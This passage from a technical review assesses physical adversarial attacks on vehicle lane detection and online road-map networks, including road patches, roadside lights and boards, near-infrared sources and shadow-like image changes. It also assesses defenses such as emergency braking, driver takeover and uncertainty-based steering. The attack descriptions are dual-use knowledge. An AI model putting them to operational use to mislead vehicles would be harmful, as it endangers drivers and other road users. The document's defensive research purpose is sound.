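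Only 1,780 of those samples were normal, so the true rate of false positives could still be as high as 0.17% per frame. At 20 frames a second, that would be two normal frames wrongly flagged each minute. The network had also trained on the same three attacks, and the attackers did not know about the network. Sahu and colleagues did not test false lanes.

The method would probably not detect a sticker or projected line. Blur and interference arise inside the camera, but these false lanes are really on the road. Each camera records them from the correct angle, and they move through successive frames just as real paint does. Comparing the detected lanes would be more useful than comparing the images, at least against road patches. A patch exploits the way a network processes a pattern, so the network might detect different lanes from different angles.

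Attackers can also design patches whose effects persist across frames. Sato and colleagues optimized theirs to keep working as the car moved. In pedestrian detection, *AdvSerial* (2026) reports that combining frames filtered out patterns with inconsistent effects, but not one that worked consistently from every view. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tested driving models that process both images and language, and found that a patch's effect typically lasted six to eight frames, long enough to pass a rule that accepts anything confirmed by three to five frames.

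### Road edges and the paths of other vehicles

A false marking doesn't move road edges or traffic, so a car could check its detected lane against them. *Where can I drive?* (2020) uses a neural network to outline the drivable corridor. This corridor remained usable in scenes where conventional lane detection failed, and the system could steer by it as a fallback. A car could also flag any detected lane that leaves the corridor, but the study did not test this or any attack. A network trained mostly on marked roads may rely on the markings to find the corridor, so a false line could shift both the corridor and the detected lane.

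*Multi-Lane Perception Using Feature Fusion Based on GraphSLAM* (2017) combines lane markings with the tracked paths of vehicles ahead. In one highway scene, the system found its own lane only because it had tracked the truck in front. At 120 meters, its lane estimate was typically off by 0.64 meters.

That would be accurate enough to expose a false lane that bends only gently. On a straight road, a false lane with curvature κ departs from the real one by κd²/2 at distance d. For a bend with a radius of two kilometers, the gap is only 10 centimeters at 20 meters, the range of LaneGuard's map check, but 3.6 meters at 120 meters. Traffic far ahead could therefore reveal a bend that LaneGuard would almost certainly miss. This assumes that the detector extends the false lane that far and that other vehicles' paths are about as accurate as the combined estimate.

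A vehicle that changes lanes also moves about 3.5 meters sideways, so one vehicle's path is weak evidence. Several vehicles following the same path are much stronger evidence, but on an empty road there are no paths to compare.

Security researchers use the same kind of comparison for objects. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks and defenses in automated driving, classifies six of nine defenses as consistency checks, including one that compares laser detections with the predicted paths of objects. A car could also combine lanes and road edges in a map built from its camera images, but *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an attack on such maps.

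### Shadows, reflections and damaged roads

A check has to cope with ordinary roads, where shadows and wet asphalt confuse lane detectors even without an attack. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* using LanEvil++, a simulated dataset with 94 scenes and 14 kinds of "illusion", each at up to five levels of severity. They trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 clean images and tested them on 50,292 others, with and without illusions.

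The tests used two standard scores, accuracy and F1. Accuracy is the share of points on the lane lines that the detector places within 20 pixels of their true position. F1 combines the share of real lines the detector finds with the share of its reported lines that are real. A line counts as correct only if more than 85% of its points are within the 20-pixel limit.

| Category | Kinds of illusion | Average drop in accuracy (points) | Average drop in F1 (points) |
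|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tire marks, guardrails | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Obstruction | Pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadow | Streetlights, fences, rails, wires | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflection | Sunlight, streetlights, vehicles | 6.9 | 13.4 |

Over the whole test set, accuracy fell by 5.27 points and F1 by 10.49. Shadows lowered accuracy the most, but reflections lowered F1 slightly more than shadows did. Severity mattered more than category, with F1 falling by 6.9 points at the mildest level and 33.9 at the most severe.

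These F1 scores fall both when the detector misses a real lane line and when it reports a false one, so they do not separate the two errors. When a car hides a lane line, the system should tolerate the missed detection, because the lane is still where it was. When the detector reports a shadow as a lane line, a check should catch this accidental false lane.

Some illusions would also be hard for the image checks. Sunlight between the shadows of a railing can form bright, narrow stripes that resemble paint. The verifier by Xu and colleagues could misclassify a strip cut along one of these stripes as a real lane line. Xu and colleagues report no separate results for shadows or reflections, so the verifier's 5% false positive rate may not hold on roads with many of them.

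The drops are for simulated images and may differ on real roads. One detector trained only on LanEvil++ scored 91.6% on TuSimple's real images, compared with 96.8% when trained on TuSimple. The gap was much wider in the other direction, with the TuSimple version scoring only 48.3% on LanEvil++. Zhang and colleagues also improved accuracy by an average of 4.2 points by training the detector on images mixed with regions that had misled it.

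### From image errors to steering

Road damage had the smallest effect on the image scores, but when Zhang and colleagues connected OpenPilot to the simulator, it made the car deviate by more than 0.285 meters, the margin on a narrow local road, in 92% of frames. In a scene with tire marks, the car hit a wall. These results are only loosely comparable with the image scores because OpenPilot uses its own detector and the team chose only two scenes per category. The team also tested a small robot on a model road. It completed 32 of 40 runs under normal conditions and 9 of 40 with shadows or surface patches.

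Sato and Chen (2022) compared image scores with steering more directly in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*. They placed simulated road patches in 100 one-second highway clips and calculated how far each of four detectors would have steered the car from the lane center. The software altered each new image to match the simulated car's movement.

| Detector | Accuracy under attack | F1 under attack | Largest deviation, on average |
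|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 68% | 31% | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 60% | 21% | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 59% | 13% | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 51% | 14% | 0.72 m |

PolyLaneNet had the lowest F1 score but kept the car closest to the center. Its lines were often in the wrong place but roughly parallel to the real ones, while SCNN's lines bent sharply. Within each detector, accuracy was also at most weakly correlated with deviation during attacks (−0.27 to 0.08).

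In normal driving, the correlations between accuracy and deviation were between −0.57 and −0.65, so higher accuracy went with smaller deviations. Sato and Chen interpret the negative sign as evidence that better scores may mean worse driving, but smaller deviations mean better driving, so the sign is evidence of the opposite. Their results undermine the image scores only under attack.

The mismatch arises partly because all lane points count equally in the scores. An error near the car usually affects the steering more than one far ahead, and an error in a neighboring lane may not matter at all. Image results can also exaggerate the danger. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that defeated a detector more than 70% of the time could still fail to affect a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control.

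Still images also can't show whether a check fails for one frame or for many in a row. The lane verifier missed 3.9% of false lines in the bounded attack. A false line looks much the same from one frame to the next, so in the worst case the verifier would miss the same 3.9% of attacks from beginning to end. If each frame were instead an independent trial, it would almost never miss 18 frames in a row, which is how many a road patch needed, on average, to bring OpenPilot to its lane line. TuSimple can't be used to tell these two cases apart because only the last frame of each clip has labeled lanes.

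Sato and Chen's own measure offers a partial solution. A simulated car steers by the lane detected in one image, then follows the true lane for the next few frames, and the measure is its largest deviation. Under attack, this value correlated strongly with the deviation in their full simulation (0.93 to 0.97). Applying the measure to the false lines that a check misses would separate harmless misses from those that push the car toward the edge of its lane. However, it requires the car's speed and position, which many lane datasets don't include.

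## Simulated drives and driver studies: takeover, braking and cautious steering

Image tests don't show what happens after a lane detector makes a mistake. The driver may steer back, the car may brake, or the software may detect that its lane estimate is unreliable and steer more cautiously. None of these responses needs a map or a second camera, and some are already possible in most new cars. Whether they happen in time depends on how the car moves and how the driver behaves, so researchers have studied them in closed-loop simulations and experiments with people.

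### Three safety layers in one simulator

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, connected OpenPilot 0.9.7 to MetaDrive, comma.ai's official simulator for OpenPilot. The car drove at 50 mph (80 km/h) toward slower traffic, starting 60 or 230 meters behind. In four of the six scenarios, the vehicle ahead held its speed, sped up, slowed down or braked to a stop. In the other two, a vehicle cut in from the next lane, or the nearer of two vehicles ahead moved out of the way.

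The team altered the network's outputs directly, as if a patch had already worked, instead of placing patches in the simulated road. One attack falsified the distance to the vehicle ahead, one falsified the curvature that OpenPilot steers by, and one did both. The team ran each attack 120 times. With no protection, every run ended in a collision or with the car out of its lane.

The team then added three layers of protection:

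- **Emergency braking** divides the distance to the vehicle ahead by the closing speed to get the time to collision. If v is the car's speed in meters per second, the car brakes at 90% of full force when that time falls below v/3.8 seconds, at 95% below v/5.8, and at 100% below v/9.8. The team tested this layer switched off, working from the falsified distance, and working from an independent sensor.
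- **Command limits** block any command outside a fixed range. They imitate the checks in the device that links OpenPilot to the car. The only figures the team gives are for speeding up (2 m/s²) and braking (3.5 m/s²), with none for steering.
- **A modeled driver** brakes hard after a collision warning or another sign of danger ahead, such as unexpected acceleration. The driver steers back to the center after a lane departure warning, or when the predicted distance to a lane line drops below half a meter. Both reactions take 2.5 seconds.

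If the layers conflict, emergency braking overrides the driver, and the driver overrides the command limits. The table shows the share of accidents that each combination prevented.

| Protection | False curvature | False curvature and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command limits | 46% | 38% |
| Emergency braking only, falsified distance | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking only, independent sensor | 41% | 42% |
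| All three, falsified distance | 47% | 50% |
| All three, independent sensor | 53% | 52% |
| Learned defense | 40% | 23% |

When only the curvature was falsified, the best combination prevented 53% of accidents. That is only six runs better than the driver alone, a difference that could be chance. When only the distance was falsified, emergency braking prevented every accident if it used an independent sensor, but only 19% if it used the falsified distance.

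Emergency braking helped against steering attacks even though it does not monitor the lane. Chen and colleagues explain that the car was accelerating toward the vehicle ahead, so the brakes stopped it before it left its lane. On an empty road, the system would not have prevented any of the attacks. At 50 mph, the first stage of braking begins 5.9 seconds before a collision. If the vehicle ahead is driving at 30 mph, that corresponds to a gap of 53 meters, so a car that starts 60 meters behind at 50 mph would brake within a second.

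With all three layers and a falsified distance, the prevention rate against false curvature stayed at about 46% when the team halved the road's friction, but fell to 18% when it cut friction by three quarters, to roughly the level of ice. The study doesn't report how often the layers would brake or steer needlessly in normal driving.

### Conflicts between the layers

Against the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but all three layers together prevented only 50 to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower rate to emergency braking overriding the driver, since most of these accidents were lane departures, which call for steering.

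The study's own figures point to a different cause. The driver with command limits but no emergency braking prevented just 38%, and adding emergency braking raised the rate. The 31-point drop therefore came with the command limits, which rank below the driver and should not have interfered. The drop amounts to 37 of 120 runs, too many to put down to chance, and the study does not explain it. The concern about priorities is still reasonable, because a car that brakes hard while blocking the driver's steering can leave its lane before it stops.

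The learned defense is a small recurrent network trained on drives without attacks. It uses the last 0.2 seconds of speed, distance, lane positions and past commands to predict how the car should steer and accelerate. The defense keeps a running sum, like LD3's, of the differences between these predictions and OpenPilot's commands. When the sum passes a threshold, the network takes over until its predictions and OpenPilot's commands agree again.

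The team assumed that the network would keep receiving correct data during an attack, so it had independent information about the lane, which an attacked car usually lacks. The network still prevented only 40% of the accidents from false curvature. It avoided nearly all forward collisions when the attack gave a false distance, but the car ended up out of its lane in 66% of those runs. The network's own steering seems to have been the problem. Chen and colleagues describe the network as a basic model, and a better controller might do much more with the same data.

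### A driver prompted by the lane detector

The modeled driver cannot see the road. It steers only in response to the lane departure warning and the distance to the lane lines, as predicted by OpenPilot's network. A false lane would normally corrupt both, which is why the lane departure warning stayed silent in the Camry test.

In the simulation, the modeled driver still got prompts because the attack changed the desired curvature but not the predicted lane lines, so the software reported the lane correctly even as the car steered out of it. A real patch would probably shift the predicted lane lines too. In *WIP*, Liang, Jiao and colleagues placed a patch in front of an older OpenPilot in another simulator, and the predicted path and both lane lines leaned the same way. If the same happened in version 0.9.7, the modeled driver might get no prompt, and the 48% could fall close to zero. The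 result therefore probably overstates how well the modeled driver would do against a real patch, although a real driver who is watching the road does not need the prompt.

Even with correct prompts, 48% is surprisingly high. On a US highway the car has 0.735 meters on each side, so it must drift 0.235 meters before it comes within half a meter of the line and the driver's 2.5 seconds begin. With a constant sideways acceleration a, the driver acts before the car touches the line only if

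√(2 × 0.735/a) − √(2 × 0.235/a) ≥ 2.5

which requires a to be less than about 0.044 m/s². At 50 mph, that is a false bend with a radius of 11 kilometers, far gentler than a typical attack. With a reaction time of one second, the limit rises to 0.28 m/s².

The driver steered in only 42% of the runs, so at least eight of the 58 prevented accidents involved no steering, and braking probably prevented those. Even without an attack, the car wandered to within half a meter of a lane line in four of the six scenarios, so the driver may sometimes have been reacting before the attack began.

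The size of the attack is also unclear. The team describes it as a 3% deviation in curvature, equal to up to 10 degrees of steering. If the 10 degrees refers to the steering wheel, a car with a 2.7-meter wheelbase and a steering ratio of 15 would accelerate sideways at 2.2 m/s² at 50 mph. It would reach the highway line in 0.8 seconds, too soon for any of the modeled drivers to respond. But 3% of the curvature of a bend with a 500-meter radius gives 0.03 m/s² at that speed, small enough for all but the slowest modeled drivers, who took 3.5 seconds to react, to respond in time.

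Drivers who reacted faster prevented more accidents. With a reaction time of one second, the driver alone prevented 78% of the accidents caused by false curvature. That share fell to 56% at 1.5 seconds and then declined unevenly to 40% at 3.5 seconds. Most of the benefit came from reacting within about a second, which is hard for someone who is not steering.

### Command limits and gentle drifts

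A false lane doesn't need a sharp bend to outrun a driver who takes 2.5 seconds. The steady sideways acceleration that moves a car 0.7 meters in that time is

a = 2y/t² = 2 × 0.7 / 2.5² ≈ 0.22 m/s²

This is about one forty-fifth of the acceleration of gravity, and many passengers would not notice it. UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering systems in Europe and many other markets, allows lane-centering systems in passenger cars to produce up to 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration. An attack could use less than one-thirteenth of that limit and still bring the car almost to the lane line before the driver acts. An attack at the limit would move the car that far in 0.7 seconds.

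Tightening the limit to 0.22 m/s² would make the system useless. At 30 m/s, the car could not follow any bend with a radius under about four kilometers, and an ordinary bend with a one-kilometer radius requires 0.9 m/s².

Command limits fail here because they don't account for the road. The same 0.9 m/s² is correct in a bend but dangerous on a straight. A limit on how far the steering may depart from the mapped curvature could be much tighter, but that would be a map check, subject to the position and heading errors that affect LaneGuard. Fixed limits are still worth having because they prevent violent swerves that no driver could correct.

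### How quickly people notice

The 2.5-second reaction time is a round figure for planning, and drivers' actual reaction times vary widely. Several studies have measured how drivers respond to "silent failures", in which the automation steers wrongly or stops steering without warning. A false lane causes this kind of failure because the software treats the lane as real.

*Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic* (Witt, Raisch and colleagues) reports the fastest reactions. The BMW researchers had 20 people drive hands-free on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona, at about 65 to 70 mph. A safety driver in the passenger seat secretly made the car drift toward the right shoulder twice, once with an urgent warning and once without. In the 18 drives with usable video, drivers put their hands on the wheel and began steering 0.4 to 1.4 seconds after the car started to move sideways.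 They reacted faster with the warning, even though the unwarned drift always came second, when they had already experienced one.

All the drivers regained control, but several cars put a wheel over the lane line, and in some cases the safety driver had to help steady the car because the driver had reacted too strongly. The team triggered drifts only when the driver was watching the road and no other vehicle was near, so the results apply to attentive people in favorable conditions. In interviews afterward, eight of the 18 drivers said that the system, not the driver, had been responsible for the driving.

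Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025), in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better...?*, recorded much slower responses. Drivers first steered an average of 3.7 seconds after the failure with their hands on the wheel and 8.5 seconds with their hands off. Every hands-on driver acted before the car crossed the lane boundary, so the drift must have been fairly slow.

In a simulator study, *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) varied how fast an automated car drifted. Twenty staff and students from the University of Leeds supervised the simulated car at 18 mph on a bend, with their hands resting loosely on the wheel. In each of 192 short trials per person, the car began to turn slightly too much or too little, as it might if it followed the wrong lane marking. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

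Let T be the time the car would need to leave its lane if nobody acted, counted until the middle of the car reaches the edge. The time still left when the average driver took over was

remaining time = 0.33 + 0.36T

so the average reaction time was 0.64T − 0.33 seconds. People do not have one fixed reaction time. They wait longer when the drift is slower, perhaps because the error has to build up before they notice it.

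This weakens the argument by LaneGuard's designers that a gradual attack gives the driver time to respond. If an attacker stretches the maneuver so that T rises from two seconds to four, the driver takes 1.3 seconds longer to react, so the remaining time grows only from 1.05 to 1.77 seconds. A slower attack is still easier to survive, but the benefit is smaller than it would be if reaction time were fixed.

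Mole and colleagues also applied their model to a car that drives straight on at 70 mph where a motorway bends with a two-kilometer radius. It leaves its lane just as fast as a car that follows a two-kilometer false bend on a straight road. T, the time until the car leaves its lane, is 2.7 seconds, and the average reaction takes 1.4 seconds. In those 1.4 seconds the car moves 0.48 meters sideways, so it would still be inside a US highway lane.

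But that driver is expecting a failure. Participants had just experienced dozens of them, with no traffic and nothing else to look at. Mole and colleagues cite evidence that surprise adds about a second to planned takeovers. With that extra second, the car has moved 1.4 meters, almost twice the highway margin. Their model predicts that the car would then leave its lane in more than 75% of such failures, both on the motorway and on a tighter rural bend. This percentage is only a rough guide, because the extra second is assumed from other experiments and the model comes from a slow drive in a simulator that did not move.

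Distraction lengthens the delay. In half of the trials, participants also listened for target letters in a stream of spoken letters. This cut the remaining time by about 0.1 seconds, made it more variable, and weakened the first steering correction by about 12%. Looking away from the road probably matters more. *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of 30 drivers at 70 mph in a moving simulator, with their hands off the wheel. At each failure, the automation switched off and the steering wheel turned by 0.2 degrees, a cue the team chose because it was hard to notice.

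All the drivers eventually responded to every failure. When they also had to search for arrows on a touchscreen, they took over later and left their lane more often. In the example car with a steering ratio of 15, turning the steering wheel 0.2 degrees produces a sideways acceleration of 0.08 m/s², about a third of what an attacker would need to succeed before a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react can respond. But the automation in this study gave up control when it failed. A car that follows a false lane keeps steering, so the driver also has to overpower the system or switch it off.

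### A hand on the wheel

Garbacik, Mastory and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving*, tested how well drivers could recover when the steering pulled unexpectedly to one side. On a closed track, 61 people drove a Jeep Cherokee with a prototype hands-free system at up to 110 km/h. Drivers with at least one hand on the wheel could control a torque of up to 1.7 newton-meters that built up at 5 newton-meters per second. Taking both hands off the wheel made recovery significantly worse.

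Unlike a cap on sideways acceleration, a cap on steering torque keeps the automated steering weak enough for the driver to overpower and correct. A gentle false lane can still move the car. The torque figure applies only to the car tested, because the same torque turns the wheels by different amounts in different steering systems.

Together with the results of Hussain and colleagues, this suggests that keeping a hand on the wheel helps the driver respond sooner and makes the correction easier. Holding the wheel does not guarantee attention, so rules on driver monitoring increasingly cover the driver's eyes as well. The Phoenix drivers, who had their hands off the wheel but were watching the road, reacted faster on average than Hussain's hands-on drivers. The two drifts were probably very different, so we can't tell from this comparison whether watching the road or holding the wheel matters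 more.

Drivers who keep steering throughout are even better protected. In *Impact of lane keeping assist system camera misalignment on driver behavior*, Romano, Maggi and colleagues (2020) studied a weaker kind of assistance that nudges the wheel toward the lane center but can't steer the car on its own. They wanted to know what happens when a workshop replaces a windshield and remounts the camera slightly crooked. A US insurance institute had already found in tests that a camera misaligned by 0.6 degrees can misplace the lane by about two thirds of a meter.

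Sixteen people drove in a simulator with the target path shifted by up to 0.66 meters. Their average position moved by only about 0.1 meters, so roughly 85% of the error did not appear in the car's position. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the average position also changed by 0.12 to 0.15 meters between the first and last drives, which had no error. But the change in position was clearly much smaller than the error, and drivers did not report a heavier workload.

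This false lane ran parallel to the real one, so a navigation map would not have revealed it. Drivers caught most of the error without being asked to check anything, and they made more small steering corrections as it grew. A car could count such corrections and treat an increase as a sign that its lane estimate is wrong, though Romano and colleagues did not test this. When a lane-centering system steers by itself, the driver makes few corrections, so this signal largely disappears until the driver takes over.

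### Steering cautiously when the detector is unsure

The software can sometimes react before the driver has anything to notice. Liang and colleagues found that OpenPilot's confidence in both lane lines dropped about ten meters before the simulated car reached the patch, and before the car had moved sideways. That is about half a second of warning at 20 meters per second. Confidence stayed fairly steady in normal driving and when a patch was too weak to work.

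In the follow-up study by Jiao and colleagues, this drop triggers the blending of a more cautious path into the original one. The cautious path starts from two kinds of uncertainty at each point on the lane lines:

σ²(total) = σ²(data) + σ²(model)

The network predicts the first term, which represents noise in the image. To estimate the second, the software runs the network 20 times on the same frame, each time with a random fifth of its units switched off, and measures how much the outputs vary. Large variation suggests that the image is unlike those the network trained on.

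The software then moves each lane line inward by its total uncertainty. Because uncertainty grows with distance, the two lines usually meet ahead and enclose a triangle that the software treats as safe. The cautious path is a weighted average of the two adjusted lines, with more weight on the more certain one. If the uncertainties add up to 30 along the left line and 10 along the right, the left line gets a weight of 10/40, or 25%, and the right line gets 75%.

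Finally, the system mixes this path with OpenPilot's original one according to the confidence score c:

path = (1 − c) × cautious path + c × original path

At a confidence of 0.3, the cautious path makes up 70% of the result. The steering controller also uses the adjusted lane lines as its boundaries, and the car brakes to a set minimum speed.

In a closed-loop simulation at 20 meters per second, patches moved the original OpenPilot 0.8 to 1.2 meters sideways. The team varied the position of the patch and the share of its surface that carried the pattern. With the defense, the car moved 0.1 to 0.4 meters, a reduction of 55 to 91%. It stayed inside a highway lane in every setting, but moving 0.4 meters would put it over the line on a narrow local road, where it has only 0.285 meters to spare. On a recorded highway drive, where the defense could not change the car's speed, it cut a deviation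 of more than 1.5 meters by 67%.

The team doesn't separate the effect of braking from that of steering in the closed-loop tests. Braking alone would help only moderately, because it gives the driver more time but the car still needs a better path. On a bend of fixed curvature, the sideways movement depends on the distance traveled, so a slower car leaves its lane at the same place but later. On the false bend with a two-kilometer radius, a car at 30 meters per second moves 1.4 meters sideways in 2.5 seconds. If it brakes at 4 m/s² from the start, it still moves 0.98 meters in that time.

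### Confident and wrong

A false lane reported with high confidence would not trigger this defense, and the uncertainty estimate can also miss it. Scatter measures how much the 20 runs disagree, not how far they are from the true lane. If all 20 place the lane one meter too far left, the model uncertainty is zero and the adjusted lines still enclose the wrong lane.

It is not hard to make a lane detector confidently wrong, as Tencent did to Tesla's with small marks. Bright old markings left after roadworks could plausibly have the same effect, since they are real paint and resemble the lines in the training images. The patches in these simulations were designed only to move the car, and the drop in confidence was a side effect. An adaptive attack could also be designed to keep the confidence score high. Jiao and colleagues did not test one, so it is unknown how much sideways movement an attacker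 would have to give up to do this.

The memory of recent frames offers little protection against a long attack. It covers 0.35 seconds, while a car at 20 meters per second takes 4.8 seconds to cross the 96-meter patch used in the confidence measurements. After about a third of a second of low confidence, every stored frame may contain the false lane.

Confidence can also fall without an attack, because of worn paint, glare or snow. The team showed that the car stays centered in a normal drive, but did not report how often confidence falls below the threshold over many hours and many kinds of road. False positives matter more here than in a check that only sounds an alarm, because each one would make the car brake hard, possibly with another vehicle close behind.

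## Attacks on the maps and sensors used for checking

An attacker who knows about a cross-check could also disturb its second source, and a shadow or an old marking might mislead both sources without any attacker. Most experiments on this problem involve maps that a car builds as it drives, because roadside objects can change them. Others involve objects that fool two kinds of sensor at once.

### Maps drawn while driving

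In online map construction, a neural network uses images from cameras around the car, usually six, to draw the nearby road as seen from above. It outputs lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings, each as a short series of points. A lane detector normally uses only the front camera and reports only lane lines. According to *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, by Lou, Hu and colleagues, companies that use the technique include the supplier Mobileye and the carmakers XPeng and Li Auto. Its main attraction is its lower cost, because nobody has to survey the roads or keep the survey current.

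An online map is a much weaker check on a detected lane than a stored map, because it is built from data captured at the same moment and often by the same camera. Tesla's 2018 "real-time HD map" had this weakness.

A car can use an online map without knowing its own position, which avoids the position and heading errors that affected LaneGuard. If a separate network draws the map, the map could also reveal a false lane that fools only the lane detector. How often the map and the lane detector would fail together is unknown, because the studies of attacks on online maps did not run a lane detector on the same images.

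### Forks drawn as straight roads

A network that draws online maps uses each part of the road to help place the rest. If a truck hides part of the right edge, the network can infer the hidden part from the left edge, since the two sides of most roads run parallel. Lou and colleagues found that this biases the network where the two sides differ. They call a scene asymmetric if one edge turns away while the other stays fairly straight, as at forks and merges.

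One study tested two networks, MapTR and VectorMapNet, on 100 symmetric and 100 asymmetric scenes from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. Without any attack, MapTR drew 31 of the asymmetric scenes as symmetric and 19 of the symmetric scenes as asymmetric. VectorMapNet made these mistakes in 60 and 7 scenes, respectively. The training data is probably part of the cause, since only about a quarter of its scenes were asymmetric.

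The team then disturbed the cameras' view with a bright light or a printed board at the roadside. Some attacks straightened the road on the map, so a turn disappeared. Others made the edge turn too early, so the map showed road where there was a curb. A standard planning program then searched for paths on the altered maps. Among 100 asymmetric frames, the share with at least one unreachable destination rose from 27% to 44%. The share in which a planned path crossed the real road edge rose from 10% to 27% with the light and 21% with the board.

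Knowing about the bias mattered less than one might expect for the early turns, since a search that tried random positions for the light and kept the best one reached 22%. The standard accuracy score was also a poor measure of danger. In the early-turn attacks with the light, it fell only from 47.1% to 44.4%, while the share of unsafe paths nearly tripled.

If an attack removes an exit from such a map, a cross-check against the map would reject a correct lane that leads into the exit. If the attack moves the road edge outward, a false lane that leaves the road could appear to stay on it. Even without an attack, a map that blocks a real destination in 27% of frames at forks and merges would raise many false alarms there.

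In the real-world test, a car with six cameras recorded eight forks, splits and merges on closed roads in an industrial park. Without interference, MapTR drew seven of the eight correctly. With the light, it drew all eight as straight roads, and with the board, it drew seven that way. Making it draw a turn too early was harder, and worked in three scenes with the light and two with the board. The network processed images from one chosen position per scene and did not steer the car, so the test shows mapping errors but not their effect on steering. The attack's effect on the map fades once the car has passed the light or board. In ordinary driving, a passing vehicle that briefly hid the start of a turn could cause the same error without any attack, which is more worrying.

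### When the other road edge helps

The attacks by Lou and colleagues often failed. Members of the same group later investigated why in *TwinIR* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) and found that a second visible road edge frequently let the network recover the true shape, so the dependence between edges that causes the bias can also correct it. They disturbed up to two places at once, using near-infrared light that people can barely see. The table combines their results with those of Lou and colleagues for attacks with light.

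| Network and sensors | Unreachable destination: no attack | One source | Up to two | Path crosses road edge: no attack | One source | Up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR, cameras | 27% | 44% | 55% | 10% | 27% | 30% |
| MGMap, cameras | 26% | 40% | 51% | 13% | 26% | 32% |
| DAMap, cameras | 26% | 41% | 53% | 14% | 25% | 33% |
| GeMap, cameras | 19% | 36% | Not tested | 10% | 26% | Not tested |
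| GeMap, cameras and lidar | 15% | 27% | Not tested | 10% | 18% | Not tested |

All rates come from 100 asymmetric frames. Such frames made up only 19% of the usable recordings, so the rates over a whole drive would be lower. Hu and colleagues also tried the attack on a vehicle moving at no more than 10 km/h. The maps changed as intended, but the team shows examples instead of a success rate. The vehicle's cameras also lacked the infrared-blocking filter that many cameras have.

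The last two rows matter most for defense. The light disturbed only the cameras, and adding lidar cut the increase in unreachable destinations from 17 points to 12 and the increase in unsafe paths from 16 points to 8. GeMap combines camera and lidar data inside one network. A cross-check would instead detect the road edge separately from lidar and compare it with the camera's version, and a light aimed at the cameras could not distort the lidar's edge. None of these studies tested such a cross-check.

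Lou and colleagues did test one defense, further training on 2,471 asymmetric scenes. With the light, unreachable destinations fell from 44% to 33% and unsafe paths from 26% to 21%. With the printed board, unreachable destinations fell by only three percentage points, and unsafe paths rose from 17% to 18%. They don't give the retrained network's planning results without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 33% the attack caused.

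### Shadows and wet asphalt

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, looked for changes that, unlike added lights or boards, could pass as ordinary weather or lighting. Starting from a recorded scene, they used a diffusion model, an image generator trained on real driving scenes, to search for similar images that kept the road layout but made MapTR's map wrong. They could direct the search toward particular changes, such as shadows or a wet road.

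Attacks meant to hide road edges cut the number MapTR detected by 58%, from 8.14 to 3.44 per scene. Planned paths then crossed an edge from the original map in 52% of scenes. Attacks meant to add edges made MapTR report an average of 1.88 extra ones per scene. In 33% of scenes, the planned path then stopped more than five meters short of its goal or moved more than 3.5 meters sideways, as if to avoid a barrier.

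The team also reports that 96% of planned paths became "unsafe" when edges disappeared, but that figure means little because it counts every path that the planning program rates as even slightly worse than the original. A printed patch that changed the number of detected edges by less than 1% still made 87% of paths "unsafe" by this measure. Lou and colleagues use "unsafe" for paths that cross a real road edge, so the two studies' rates can't be compared.

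Cleaning the images helped little, as with the road patches. Compression, filtering and a second diffusion model restored 19% to 36% of the hidden edges, compared with 54% to 81% when the attack was digital noise. The second diffusion model did better against added edges, removing 78% of them.

Whether such scenes occur on real roads is less certain. Two AI models classified 80% and 84% of the altered images as realistic, but the study reports no human ratings. In a small road test, team members copied the main shapes in chalk. MapTR then failed to detect a lane divider in one scene and detected a nonexistent pedestrian crossing in another. The team did not try arbitrary chalk marks for comparison, so the test can't show whether the particular pattern mattered.

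The best evidence that the weakness occurs without an attack comes from unaltered recordings. Out of 6,008 samples, Wang and colleagues picked 50 where MapTR had missed the most and 50 where it had both missed and invented the most. The planned path left the road in 24% of the first group and 28% of the second. These are rare cases, chosen because MapTR did badly on them.

Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, comparing the map with lidar or radar, checking that it stays consistent over time, and checking that shadows match the sun's position. Lidar seems the most useful of these, since shadows shouldn't affect it.

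### One object against two sensors

Checking one sensor against a different kind is only safe if no single cause can mislead both. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed a 3D-printed object that software combining camera and lidar would miss, and it still worked when real sensors recorded it. This was the first study of this kind of attack on sensor fusion in automated driving. The object affected both sensors at once without the attacker having to time anything, although many designers had assumed that an attacker would not reach every sensor at the same time.

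The object was an obstacle rather than a false lane, and later research has mostly studied obstacles too. A 2026 survey, *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, describes objects that mislead camera, lidar and radar together, and attacks that falsify only the lidar data but keep it consistent with the camera image. The survey's own simulation combined false infrared and lidar signals to create objects that weren't there. Of the 48 studies it covers, three tried to mislead lane detection, all by attacking only the camera.

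The equivalent attack on lane detection may not need a specially shaped object, because real road paint could plausibly register on both sensors. Barriers and curbs detected by lidar would be a better check than markings. Laser positioning would also be better, since it hardly changed in the LD3 study when the markings moved.

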